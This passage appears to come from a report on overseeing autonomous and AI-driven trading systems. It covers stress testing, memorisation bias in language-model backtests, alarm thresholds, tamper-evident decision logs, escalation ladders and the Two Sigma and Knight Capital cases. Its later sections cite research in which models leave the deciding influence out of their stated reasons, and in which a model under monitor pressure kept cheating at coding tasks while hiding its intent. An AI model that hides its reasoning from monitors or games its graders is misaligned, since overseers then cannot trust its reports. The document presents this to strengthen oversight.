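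The parallel run also speeds up the comparison of profits, because many of the same market movements affect both versions. If each has 10% volatility and their returns have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between them has a volatility of 6.3%. A shortfall of 10% a year then reaches twice its standard error after about 19 months instead of four years. However, the approved version's results are hypothetical and leave out the effect its orders would have had on prices.

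## Stress tests and alarm thresholds

To judge a system during a crisis, the risk officer needs to know how the approved version behaves under stress, but live records seldom show this. Han and Lin's 14 years of data contained only 13 periods of stress, and a system the firm approved after a quiet year may not have traded through any.

Stress tests can supply a baseline for judging a system's behaviour in a live crisis. Before approval, the officer runs the system through as many past and invented crises as possible and records its exposure, turnover and other behaviour. For example, its exposure might end between 0.5 and 0.9 in all 40 tests, then stand at 1.1 in the first live crisis. If the live system were behaving as it did in the tests, a reading above all 40 would occur about one time in 41. This assumes the 40 crises were different from each other. Forty variations on March 2020 would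 be much weaker evidence, because the system would probably respond to all of them in the same way.

The stress baseline should stay separate from the calm one. If exposure is usually about 1.4 in calm markets and 0.5 under stress, a pooled baseline would run from 0.5 to 1.4, and a worrying exposure of 1.1 under stress would look normal.

European rules already require firms to test how their trading algorithms behave. But according to *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, respondents to an ESMA review widely felt that the required stress tests gave artificial and unhelpful results.

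### Replays, invented crises and simulated markets

A historical replay feeds the system the recorded prices and news of a past crisis in their original order. It preserves details that nobody would think to invent, but the recorded prices can't react to the system's orders. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, replayed Chinese share prices to language-model agents with some care for realism. For example, an agent could not sell a share that had fallen by its daily limit. Every other sale, whatever its size, went through at the next day's opening price for a fee of 0.15%. That is reasonable for the agents' accounts of one million yuan. A fund that sold $200 million under these rules would pay $0.3 million, but if every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 2%, the real cost would be about $4 million.

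Invented crises can include unprecedented events, such as a 15% fall in shares on the day the news feed fails. But the person designing them may choose market movements that are very unlikely to happen together, or only those that people already fear. *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019) describes a method that starts from a loss and uses a computer to search for the most plausible market movement that would cause it. Plausibility depends on the Mahalanobis distance, which is the square root of the turbulence index.

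For the example fund, the most plausible way to lose 2% in a day is for all four strategies to fall by 2%. Using volatility and correlation estimates from calm markets, this fall is five standard deviations from the average. If volatility doubles and the correlations rise to 0.8, it is 1.7 standard deviations away. An officer who uses the calm-market estimates may reject a realistic crisis as too extreme. The calculation also assumes that positions stay fixed, but an autonomous system would trade during the fall, so the result is best used as the opening shock of a longer test.

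In a simulated market, the system's own orders move prices. Suppose a system with a large holding sells $20 million of a share for each 1% that the price falls, and every $100 million of sales lowers the price by another 2%. Each 1% fall then causes a further 0.4%, and

total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − further fall caused by each 1%)

An initial 5% fall grows to 8.3%, or to 25% if buyers withdraw and the price effect doubles. In a replay of the same 5% fall, the system would sell $100 million at the recorded prices and appear harmless.

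The weak point of the simulation is its estimate of how much the firm's own orders move prices. A firm can estimate this from its orders in ordinary markets but has little evidence for a crisis, so it makes sense to run the test at one, two and four times the ordinary estimate. Simulations with many AI agents add the reactions of other traders, but those reactions are also assumptions.

### Stressing the correlation matrix

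An invented crisis for a whole fund also needs a set of correlations. A simple method is to blend the current matrix with one in which all correlations are high:

stressed correlation = (1 − θ) × current correlation + θ × high correlation

where θ runs from 0 for no stress to 1 for full stress. If the high correlation is 0.9 and θ is 0.5, the correlations in the example fund rise from 0.2 to 0.55 and its volatility rises from 6.3% to 8.1%. At a θ of 0.8, the fund is just above its 9% limit. The blend of two valid matrices is always valid. Any portfolio's variance under the blend is a weighted average of its variances under the two matrices, and neither of those can be negative.

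The *Triptych* paper describes an older method, by Christopher Finger, that blends the returns themselves. It replaces each strategy's return with a weighted average of that return (weight 1 − θ) and the average return of all the strategies (weight θ). The officer then restores the original volatilities. In the example fund, a θ of 0.25 raises the correlations to 0.39, and 0.5 raises them to 0.64. The officer can also apply the method to only one group of holdings, such as shares.

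Editing correlations one by one is riskier. Suppose the officer expects strategy 1 to move closely with strategies 2 and 3 in a crisis, so sets those two correlations to 0.9 and leaves the others at 0.2. No set of returns can have these correlations, because if strategies 2 and 3 both follow strategy 1 that closely, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. The mistake is easy to miss because the fund's volatility comes out at a plausible 7.6%. But a portfolio that holds €1 in each of strategies 2 and 3 and is short €1.80 of strategy 1 would have a negative variance, which is impossible, as *Forecasting Portfolio Risk in Normal and Stressed Markets* points out.

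Even when all correlations are equal, they must exceed −1 ÷ (n − 1) for n assets, a condition given in *Fragility of Minimum-Variance Portfolios* (2026). For four strategies, the limit is −0.33. At −0.4, the example fund would have a variance of −0.0005, which is impossible.

*Graph-Based Correlation Matrix Generation* (2026) warns that careless changes to single entries almost always make a matrix invalid. The danger is greater with many assets, when some eigenvalues are already close to zero, than with four strategies. Missing data can also make a matrix invalid. In an example with four Dutch shares and the euro–dollar rate, *On near and the nearest correlation matrix* (2013) leaves one day out of one correlation, and the smallest eigenvalue becomes −0.089. A negative eigenvalue means that the matrix is invalid, so the officer should check the smallest eigenvalue before using any stressed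 matrix.

A computer can repair an invalid matrix by finding the nearest valid one. *Projection methods in conic optimization* (2011) reports that this is practical for up to about 5,000 assets. For strategies 1 to 3, the repair changes the correlations from 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 to about 0.80, 0.80 and 0.27. The crisis is then milder than the officer intended, and one combination of the three strategies still appears to carry no risk.

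A stress test that only raises correlations is unsuitable for some positions. According to the *Triptych* paper, supposedly independent strategies began to move together in February 2018, while pairs of assets that traders had bought and shorted against each other became less correlated. A fund that holds such pairs needs a second test in which their correlation falls.

Chmielowski (2025), in *Notes on Correlation Stress Tests*, has a more basic objection, which is that the result depends on how the officer describes the portfolio. Suppose shares have 12% volatility, bonds have 6%, and their correlation rises from 0 to 0.1. Someone who tracks a 60/40 portfolio and the difference between shares and bonds would see the first one's volatility rise from 7.6% to 7.8% and the second one's fall from 13.4% to 12.9%. What was purely a correlation stress in one description changes volatilities in the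 other. Chmielowski proposes a distance between covariance matrices that does not depend on the description:

distance = √(½ Σ (ln λᵢ)²)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the first matrix's inverse multiplied by the second matrix. Raising the example fund's correlations from 0.2 to 0.5 is a distance of 0.66, and raising them to 0.8 is a distance of 1.78. The officer can compare these figures with the distances between past calm and stressed periods to judge whether a test is too mild.

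### Models that already know the crisis

A replay of a past crash tests a language model's memory as well as its judgement. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) shows that models recall exact economic and financial figures from before the end of their training data, even when told not to use later knowledge. It argues that no one can separate memory from judgement by looking at the output alone.

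Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, measured the effect of a model's memory on trading results. They ran five designs of trading agent, all built on a model whose training ended in October 2023, in two periods when the market rose by about 13%. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in late 2024 than in mid-2021. The periods may have differed in other ways, so memory may not explain the whole decline. When the researchers altered the prices, news or other inputs from earlier periods, 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. This is more troubling for stress tests, which work by changing the inputs and observing the response.

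The cleanest remedy is to test only on events after the training data end. The falls of July and October 2026 are useful for this until vendors train new models on them. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) goes further and collects forecasts of economic figures before the figures are published. But recent periods rarely contain many crises, and Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, consider them too short for reliable conclusions about returns. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, show how much the choice of period can matter. Their agents, which saw no company names, achieved a Sharpe ratio of 1.40 in the first seven months of 2025, but in a longer test the method did well in volatile markets and less well in steadily rising ones.

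Disguising the assets and dates makes older crises usable again in stress tests. Zhu and colleagues replaced both with codes and gave agents only prices and figures calculated from those prices. When the real stock codes were visible, one model bought a share as a "defensive blue-chip", although nothing in its data described the company. Given the same numbers with disguised codes, it declined to trade in all 25 cases. The researchers then asked ten models to identify the share and the date from the disguised data. The best model got both right in 1.5% of cases, although it was allowed five guesses at the share and any date within seven trading days of the true one counted as correct.

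Lopez-Lira and colleagues, by contrast, found that masking fails. The difference may come from what remained visible, because economic series and news contain more clues than a few price statistics. A famous crash may also be easier to recognise than an ordinary month, so masking that works on most dates could fail on the ones that matter in a stress test.

A disguise can also remove information that the system needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, found that models predicted credit downgrades significantly better from original texts than from anonymised ones, and that memory did not explain the difference. To measure this effect, the officer can run the system with and without the disguise on data from after the model's training. Memory can't help in either run, so any difference comes from the disguise. If the disguise raises average exposure from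 0.7 to 0.9 on this data, the officer shouldn't compare a disguised crisis test directly with live behaviour.

Memory distorts some tests more than others. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a comparison in which models trained only on text from before each test date were about as profitable at forecasting next-day returns from news as a much larger ordinary model. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) treats whether a model has memorised outcomes and whether those memories affect its forecasts as separate questions. A firm can do a rough check by asking the model what happened after each test date, without giving it any data. If the model's trades are much better on the dates it remembers, the test is probably measuring memory.

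### Scoring behaviour and planting faults

Even an uncontaminated test needs a way to separate good behaviour from good luck. In *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (May 2026), Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman scored the decisions behind a system's forecasts of share prices for 20 large American companies. Each day the system classifies the market as normal or abnormal, blends the forecasts of two models accordingly, and adjusts its own settings by reinforcement learning.

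The researchers gave three language models (GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro) the logs of 200 five-day episodes from 2011 to 2016. Each model scored the system from 1 to 5 on how well it recognised market conditions, chose between forecasts, adapted, matched its caution to volatility, avoided contradictions and recovered from errors.

To check the scores, researchers planted six types of fault in the logs of 60 episodes, each aimed at a different score. One reversed the normal or abnormal label but left the evidence for it unchanged, and another set every adjustment to zero. The targeted score fell by 1.6 to 2.4 points on average, and the other five by about 0.3. The three judges agreed fairly well. Their agreement coefficient (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) ranged from 0.74 for caution to 0.85 for recognising market conditions, but only the higher figure appears in the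 abstract.

The average of the six scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the Sharpe ratio over the next 20 trading days. For single scores it ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. There are several reasons to doubt that behaviour alone explains these figures:

- The scores were lower in volatile markets. The score for caution averaged 3.4 when the VIX was below 15 and 2.1 when it was 25 or more. If returns were also worse in those markets, volatility would produce a correlation by itself, and the paper reports none within each band of volatility.
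- Six years contain only about 75 separate periods of 20 trading days, so many of the 200 results overlap.
- The judges' training data cover 2011 to 2016, and the logs contain share prices and VIX readings. A judge might recognise an episode and score it with hindsight.
- Al Ridhawi and colleagues report that the system predicted the direction of the next day's price correctly 71% of the time, against 50% for a simple benchmark. This is so high for daily share prices that someone should first rule out a leak of later data.

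The study did not compare the judges with human experts, and vendors can change the judges at any time. The planted faults are better evidence than the correlations because the researchers knew what was wrong. But several of these faults contradict other entries in the same log, so a few lines of code could find them too, and real faults may be subtler.

They also penalised low scores in further training, which cut the forecast error from 0.61% to 0.54% on data from 2017 to 2025. A firm that does this can no longer use the same scores as an independent check, because the system has been trained to get high scores from the judges. A risk officer can still use the planted faults to test any monitor before relying on it.

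### Setting the alarm level

Suppose an alarm goes off in 54 of 60 test weeks with a planted fault and in 10 of 200 normal ones. It catches 90% of the faults and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the live system misbehaves in one week out of 100, then 1,000 weeks will produce about nine true alarms and 50 false ones, so only about 15% of alarms will be real. If a higher threshold catches 70% of the faults and cuts the false-alarm rate to 1%, the same 1,000 weeks will produce about seven true alarms and ten false ones. The better threshold depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with an unnecessary investigation.

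False alarms add up across monitors. If 20 independent monitors each have a daily false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

That is about 45 days in a trading year. Frequent false alarms encourage fatigue, complacency and generous risk limits. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts*, based on 2021 interviews with 19 practitioners, lists all three among the greatest threats to firms' controls.

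To cut the combined false-alarm rate to 1%, the firm would have to set each monitor's rate at 0.05%. If readings follow the bell curve, this raises each threshold from 2.3 to 3.3 standard deviations above average. A fault that shifts a reading by three standard deviations would then trigger its monitor on the first day only 39% of the time, compared with 75% before.

This arithmetic fails under stress because the monitors are no longer independent. Suppose a crisis raises all 20 readings by two standard deviations although the system's policy is unchanged. With the original thresholds, each monitor then goes off on 37% of days, so about seven go off on an average day. If the monitors were independent and nothing had changed, five or more alarms on one day would happen about once in 700,000 days, so the officer might conclude that the system had failed. A better check is to compare the number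 of alarms with the number that the approved version set off in crisis tests. If the approved version averaged seven alarms a day and never exceeded 11, eight live alarms would be unremarkable, but 16 would be unusual even for a crisis.

Adjusting thresholds for volatility reduces these false alarms but can hide the event the officer is looking for. Suppose the example fund has €100 million of capital, and its usual daily volatility is 0.4%. A fixed threshold of three standard deviations sounds an alarm at a daily loss of €1.2 million. An adjusted threshold is three times the fund's latest estimated volatility. A combined threshold can use the volatility that the approved positions would have in today's market, with a cap of €2.4 million. If returns follow the bell curve and the estimates have caught up, the share of days with an alarm is:

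| Situation | Fixed | Adjusted to the fund's own volatility | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm market, positions as approved | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Market volatility triples | 16% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| The system doubles its positions | 6.7% | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| Both | 31% | 0.1% | 16% |

The adjusted threshold treats all four situations alike. When the system doubles its positions, the fund's volatility doubles and the threshold rises with it. The combined threshold avoids this because the system's trades do not change the approved positions. The cap is still necessary because a system whose orders make the market more volatile would also raise the combined threshold. The firm should set the cap by the loss it can bear, which does not grow when the market is volatile.

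Thresholds based on recent behaviour have a similar flaw. Al Ridhawi and colleagues count a forecast error as large if it is more than one standard deviation above the average of the previous 20 days. They use this to find the days after which the system ought to recover, but it would make a poor alarm for lasting damage. Suppose the error averages 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.2%, which puts the threshold at 0.8%. The average then jumps to 1.0% and stays there. After seven such days, the threshold has risen above 1.0%, and a typical bad day no longer sets off the alarm. A threshold calculated from the approval tests would stay at 0.8%.

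## What to log and how to trace a decision

When an alarm goes off, the risk officer has to explain particular trades. Positions and fills show what the system did. To find out why it did so, and whether the approved version would have done the same, the officer needs a record of everything that went into the decision. The system has to make that record when it makes the decision, because much of the material disappears as statistical offices revise their figures, news sites edit their articles, and vendors replace their models.

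### The record of one decision

Suppose the volatility of strategy 4 in the example fund has doubled to 20%, so that a quarter of the capital supplies half of the risk. The fund has €100 million and no leverage. The system decides to halve the strategy's position, and the risk officer then slows the sale because there are few buyers. A short record of this decision might be:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
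| Decision number | 417 |
| Times (UTC) | Inputs frozen 14:02:07.318; decision 14:02:09.846; first order 14:02:10.002 |
| Inputs | Saved copy of prices, 212 headlines, positions and cash |
| Versions | Policy 3.2, sizing rule 1.8, instructions 41 |
| Vendor model | Exact identifier returned with the answer, and the settings used |
| Forecast and uncertainty | Strategy 4 returns 4% over a year; standard error 20% (10% at approval) |
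| Positions before | €25.0m in each strategy; fund volatility 8.1% |
| Limits in force | Fund volatility 9%; a quarter of the risk from each strategy |
| Alarm | 14:02:08.001, strategy 4 supplies 49% of the risk |
| Target | Strategy 4 cut to €12.5m |
| Human override | 14:05:31, risk officer caps the day's sales at €8m; reason: thin trading |
| Orders and fills | 80 sales of €100,000; 79 filled, on average 0.06% below the price at the decision |
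| Positions after | Strategy 4 at €17.1m, 35% of the risk; fund volatility 6.9% |
| Link to the previous record | Hash of record 416 |

The system was going to sell €12.5 million, but the officer reduced the total to €7.9 million. Someone who had only the positions would underestimate how cautious the system was and how strongly it responds to uncertainty. The times also matter because they show that the system chose the orders placed before 14:05:31 and the officer chose the smaller total afterwards.

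The log has to store copies of the inputs rather than links, because the content at a link can change. If an economy's growth was first reported as 0.4% and later revised to 0.1%, a replay with the revised figure could make a sensible purchase look like a blunder. Anything a language-model agent fetched with a search tool also has to be copied. For a vendor's product, the log needs the exact version as well as the name, since several versions may be sold under the same name.

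Decisions that led to no order need a record too. Otherwise the officer can't calculate how often the system abstains, or check what information it had on the day it failed to sell. The log should also include orders that the gateway refused.

Storage is rarely an obstacle for slower systems. If each record takes 500 kilobytes and the system makes 1,000 decisions a day, five years of records take about 625 gigabytes. At ten million decisions a day, the same records would take five terabytes daily, so a system that fast should save the market data once and have each record refer to it.

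### Replaying a decision

Replaying a fixed algorithm from its archived version and saved inputs should reproduce the recorded decision exactly. If it doesn't, an input is missing from the record, or someone has changed the record or the software. Replaying a random sample of records is a useful way to find these problems before an investigation depends on the records. If 1% of them can't be replayed, a sample of 300 will contain at least one of those 95% of the time.

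Language models may give a different answer each time, so a single replay is weak evidence. If the officer replays decision 417 fifty times and the system cuts strategy 4 by about half in 46 of them, as the log records, the decision was typical. If none of the fifty replays gives the recorded decision, its probability was probably below 6%. That doesn't prove that anyone altered the log, because a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day will produce about 50 daily that had only a one-in-twenty chance. The officer should therefore check whether mismatches are more frequent than chance would explain.

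When a vendor withdraws a model, nobody can rerun its part of a decision, but the firm can still replay the later steps if it saved the model's outputs. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund that rents a model to turn news into lists of numbers, and note that replaying the step from forecasts to positions doesn't require access to a model's weights. With the saved numbers, the fund could establish that its own sizing rule worked correctly. It could not test how the withdrawn model would have responded to a different headline, which is usually the question after a loss.

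An online learner updates its parameters as it runs, so those it used at 14:02 may have been overwritten by 14:03. Saving a system with ten million parameters takes about 40 megabytes. Doing so every minute of an eight-hour day takes 19 gigabytes, which is manageable for one system. The alternative is to save the system each evening and log every later update, including any random numbers used, so that the officer can rebuild its state at any moment. If one update is missing, the reconstruction is unreliable from that point on.

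No replay reproduces the market's response, so the prices at which another version would have sold remain an estimate.

### Making alterations visible

Someone whose bonus or job depends on the log has a reason to edit it. The usual protection is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different string. Each record stores the hash of the one before it:

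hashₙ = H(recordₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

If someone later moves the override in record 417 from 14:05 to 14:01, the record's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in record 418. To hide the edit, that person has to recalculate every later hash, which takes seconds for anyone who controls the whole log. The firm should send the latest hash every evening to someone that person can't influence, such as the fund's auditor. The auditor can't deduce any trades from the hash, but can later use it to check whether the log up to that evening has changed. Records added since the last hash was sent can still be edited without detection, and sending the hash hourly shortens that period.

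The chain protects records only after the system has written them, so it can't detect an entry that was false from the start or a record that was never made. For trades, the officer can compare the log with the broker's statement. If the broker lists 400 fills and the log contains 397, three are unexplained. Abstentions have no outside record, so the system should number each decision when it freezes the inputs, before anyone knows the outcome. A gap in the numbering then shows that a record is missing.

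### Unapproved changes and the Two Sigma case

A complete record of decisions can still mislead if the system has changed and nobody noticed. The log should have a separate entry for each retraining, new parameter, edited instruction, different data source, raised limit and new vendor model. Each entry should give the time, the old and new versions, the reason for the change, the result on the probe set, and the names of the person who made the change and the different person who approved it.

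Someone who secretly changes the system will not log the change. To detect such changes, the system can hash its code and parameters at every decision and compare the result with the approved hash. A mismatch sets off an alarm at the first decision after the change. An online learner would constantly fail this check because its parameters keep changing, so the firm has to approve the learning rule and a range for the parameters, and check instead that the rule is unchanged and the parameters are within range.

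The best-documented case of changes after approval comes from Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades by statistical models. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (2025), the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the indictment of Jian Wu, who built forecasting models there. Prosecutors allege that after the firm approved and released his models, he secretly changed their parameters, which significantly altered how the models behaved. They also allege that he tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. According to the indictment, when the firm discovered the scheme, he changed the parameters again to conceal what he had done.

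The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets supervisor, sued Wu on the same day. Its account, *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), covers at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu told Two Sigma that the models produced unique forecasts, but his changes allegedly made them copy the forecasts of its other models. The firm then traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it had not intended. Certain clients lost at least $165 million, which the firm repaid. These are all allegations, and Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

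Other funds gained from the changes, by about $450 million according to a 2023 Wall Street Journal report. If that figure is right, the changes raised the firm's total profit, and an officer watching the total would have seen no reason to investigate.

Risk limits might not have helped either. If strategy 4 in the example fund began to copy strategy 1, their correlation would rise to 1 and the fund's volatility would rise from 6.3% to 7.1%, well within the 9% limit. The two strategies would each account for 30% of the fund's risk instead of 25%. Daily correlations of the models' forecasts would reveal the copying much sooner than returns would, at least if the copy was close.

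The SEC settled with Two Sigma in January 2025. The SEC found that employees had recognised weaknesses in some of the firm's investment models by March 2019, and that the firm did not address them until August 2023. Many employees could write to the database that held the models' parameters. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings.

If the allegations are right, approval covered a model's release but did not prevent or detect later edits to its parameters. A hash check would have caught those edits, provided that whoever could change the parameters could not also change the list of approved hashes. A separate safeguard against the alleged misuse of test data is to store a hash of the data with each approval and have someone other than the modeller choose the data.

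A firm also has to decide which changes need approval. The Dutch supervisor, the AFM, asks firms to apply one consistent definition of a trading algorithm and of a material change to it (*Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified*, 2026). A definition covering only code would have excluded most of what Wu is accused of.

### Order records, clocks and retention in law

European law requires much less than the record above. The main text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, which the AFM was still applying in its 2026 reviews. Its Article 28, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 28 Content and format of order records*, applies to firms that use high-frequency techniques, meaning very fast systems that send large numbers of orders. These firms must record the details of every order immediately after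 submitting it and keep the records for five years from the date of submission. The British copy of the rule, *High-Frequency Algorithmic Trading Technique and Final Provisions*, sets the same period.

The FCA's *Content and format of order records as referred to in Article 28*, the British version of the annex, includes a field for a code identifying the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision, so an investigator can connect an order with an algorithm. The rule does not require the firm to keep the inputs, forecast or parameters behind the order.

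RTS 6 requires every firm it covers, including slower traders, to record when it made a material change to its trading software, what the change was, who made it and who approved it. Another EU regulation, MiFIR, requires investment firms in general to keep data on their orders and transactions for five years.

Since 2 March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (2025) has required members, participants and users of trading venues to synchronise their clocks with Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). For high-frequency trading, its annexes allow a clock error of at most 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) and require timestamps to 0.1 microseconds or finer. The limit is one second for voice trading, negotiated trades and requests for quotes that a person answers. The text that the Commission adopted in June 2025 has no row for slower algorithmic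 trading, for which the previous regulation allowed one millisecond. One millisecond is still a sensible standard for firms that trade this way.

A firm's clock and a venue's clock can disagree even when both record fine timestamps. Suppose the firm records a sale, and the venue's timestamp for a fall in price is 150 microseconds later. If each clock may be wrong by 100 microseconds in either direction, the fall may have come first, and the timestamps cannot show whether the system caused it or reacted to it. The order of events is much more reliable within one machine, on a single clock.

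Firms must also be able to identify the exact point where they apply a timestamp, show that this point stays the same, and review the arrangement at least once a year. If an order takes two milliseconds to pass from the policy to the gateway, moving the timestamp from one to the other would make the system appear two milliseconds slower even though its speed had not changed.

The closest American requirement for a firm like Two Sigma is Rule 204-2 under the Investment Advisers Act. It requires an adviser to keep a memorandum of each order for five years, with the order's terms, the person who recommended the trade and the person who placed it. The rule was written for human decisions and does not require advisers to record an algorithm's version. American brokers report the life of each order to a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. As of 2025, brokers' clocks had to be within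 50 milliseconds of official time for automated orders, 500 times the tolerance in the European rule for high-frequency traders.

The United States is stricter about tampering, at least for brokers. Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail complete enough to recreate the original. A hash chain alone wouldn't satisfy the rule, because a hash can reveal that someone changed a record but can't restore the original.

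The example fund trades slowly through a broker, so most of the European rules on orders and clocks would probably apply to the broker. The broker would hold the records of orders and fills, but only the fund could hold the other records needed to trace a decision.

### Reasons written by language models

Language-model agents can add a paragraph of reasons to each record, which helps investigators decide where to look. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, for example, the phrase "defensive blue-chip" was a strong clue that the model was using its memory of the company.

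A model's plausible explanation for a trade is weak evidence of what caused it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models exam questions with a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Later models may do better, and exam questions are not trades, but the experiment shows that a fluent explanation can leave out the deciding influence.

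A firm can repeat the experiment on its own system. Suppose the officer adds an analyst's comment to 100 saved situations, and in 40 of them the agent's position changes by more than it normally varies between repeated runs. If the comment appears in the written reasons for only 22 of those 40, a known influence is missing from the other 18, or 45%. The officer should expect similar omissions in the live log.

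The best check on a single trade is to replay the decision with the stated reason removed from the agent's inputs. Suppose the agent wrote that it sold strategy 4 because of a central bank statement. If it sells in 18 of 20 replays with the statement and in 17 of 20 without it, the statement probably made little difference, though 20 runs could miss a moderate effect. If it sells in only 4 of 20 without the statement, the statement clearly mattered. The test can also understate the statement's influence if other headlines discuss it, because removing the original then removes almost no information.

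Some vendors return only a summary of a model's reasoning, which may omit more. The firm can also make the written reasons less reliable by penalising the agent in training for reasons that a monitor flags. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that under strong pressure of this kind a model kept cheating at programming tasks but stopped writing down its intention to cheat. A firm that wants to use written reasons in investigations should therefore keep them out of the training reward.

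## Escalation, human intervention and stopping

A faulty system can lose much of a firm's capital within an hour, and explaining a trade can take days, so the firm has to decide in advance which alarms restrict the system, how severely, and who may impose or lift each restriction. Switching everything off is rarely the best first response, because a fund whose risk has risen usually has to trade to reduce it.

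### A ladder of responses

The example fund might use the following escalation ladder. The figures are illustrative, and each firm would set its own from its stress tests.

| Step | Trigger | Who may act | Time allowed | Condition for return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notify | One alarm | The monitor, automatically | The risk officer replies within 15 minutes | The officer records the cause |
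| Slow trading | The system makes over 10% of the trades in an asset, or the price falls 1% while it sells | The gateway or the officer | One minute | One hour below both levels |
| Require approval | Model uncertainty above its highest level in the approval tests | The officer | 15 minutes | One day within the tested range |
| Reduce-only mode | Fund volatility above 9% | The gateway | Before the next order | Three days below 8% |
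| Simpler policy | The probe set shows an unapproved change | The officer | One hour | A corrected version passes the probe set and a second person approves it |
| Stop | Orders that match no recorded decision, or ten times the usual number of orders | The gateway, the officer or the trading desk | Seconds | Someone has found and repaired the cause, and a person outside the desk agrees |

The firm can skip steps. If orders match no decision, it should stop the system immediately, even if no earlier alarm has gone off. If nobody answers a notification within 15 minutes, the gateway should move to the next step automatically.

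The conditions for lifting a restriction are stricter than the triggers for imposing it. If reduce-only mode ended as soon as volatility fell to 8.9%, the system could buy, cross 9% again and have to sell what it had just bought.

Reduce-only mode can increase risk when one position hedges another. In the earlier example where the fourth strategy offset the other three, closing it raised the fund's volatility from 6.3% to 7.0%. The gateway should therefore calculate how each sale would change the whole fund's risk and refer to the officer any sale that would increase it.

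The simpler policy has to be ready before the crisis, and might be the last approved version or a rule that cuts every position by the same percentage. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for financial supervision, warned in draft guidance of June 2026 that returning to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible for some kinds of AI. It also suggested using a simpler or non-AI system, even one that performs worse, where a firm can't otherwise control the risk of a model it can't explain. A firm could check whether the simpler policy still works with current data by running it every day without sending its orders.

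### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital made a software failure worse by going back to old code, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers that sent orders to the market. On that server, a setting in customers' orders activated code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had disabled the code's count of shares already traded, so the server kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests.

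In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led Knight to make more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with a $3.5 billion long position in 80 of the stocks and a $3.15 billion short position in the other 74, and it lost over $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10%.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails naming the error before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. After the opening, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limit, raise an alarm or block orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

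Technicians then looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Assuming a steady rate, Knight added about $148 million of positions and lost about $10 million each minute. An automatic $2 million position limit would have stopped the orders in about a second. A person who disconnected the system after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, or possibly less, because smaller positions are cheaper to close. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a control the SEC found missing, would have caught the fault without a forecast or risk model.

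Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk used test data to quote prices in the live market, but it repaired only the system involved. The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty, which Knight paid without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's system sent millions of orders for no legitimate reason, so an automatic stop would have done little harm. The case is weaker evidence for stopping a strategy that is merely losing money, since some losses are normal in trading.

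### Who may stop the system

Traders should be able to stop the system, but they shouldn't be the only people who can, because their pay can reward them for waiting. Suppose a trader receives 10% of any profit and bears none of the losses, and leaving a suspect system on has an even chance of making €2 million or losing €3 million. On average, the firm loses €0.5 million before paying the trader, while the trader gains €0.1 million. The risk officer therefore needs the power to stop the system without the desk's consent, and the desk should not be able to restart it alone.

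European law separates the roles to some extent. According to *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, Article 12 of RTS 6 requires firms to have a kill function for cancelling unexecuted orders, and Article 2 requires compliance staff to have direct or indirect access to it. Article 16 requires both the trading desk and an independent risk function to monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of detecting possible disorder. At the pace of Knight's failure, five seconds would have allowed another 7,400 trades.

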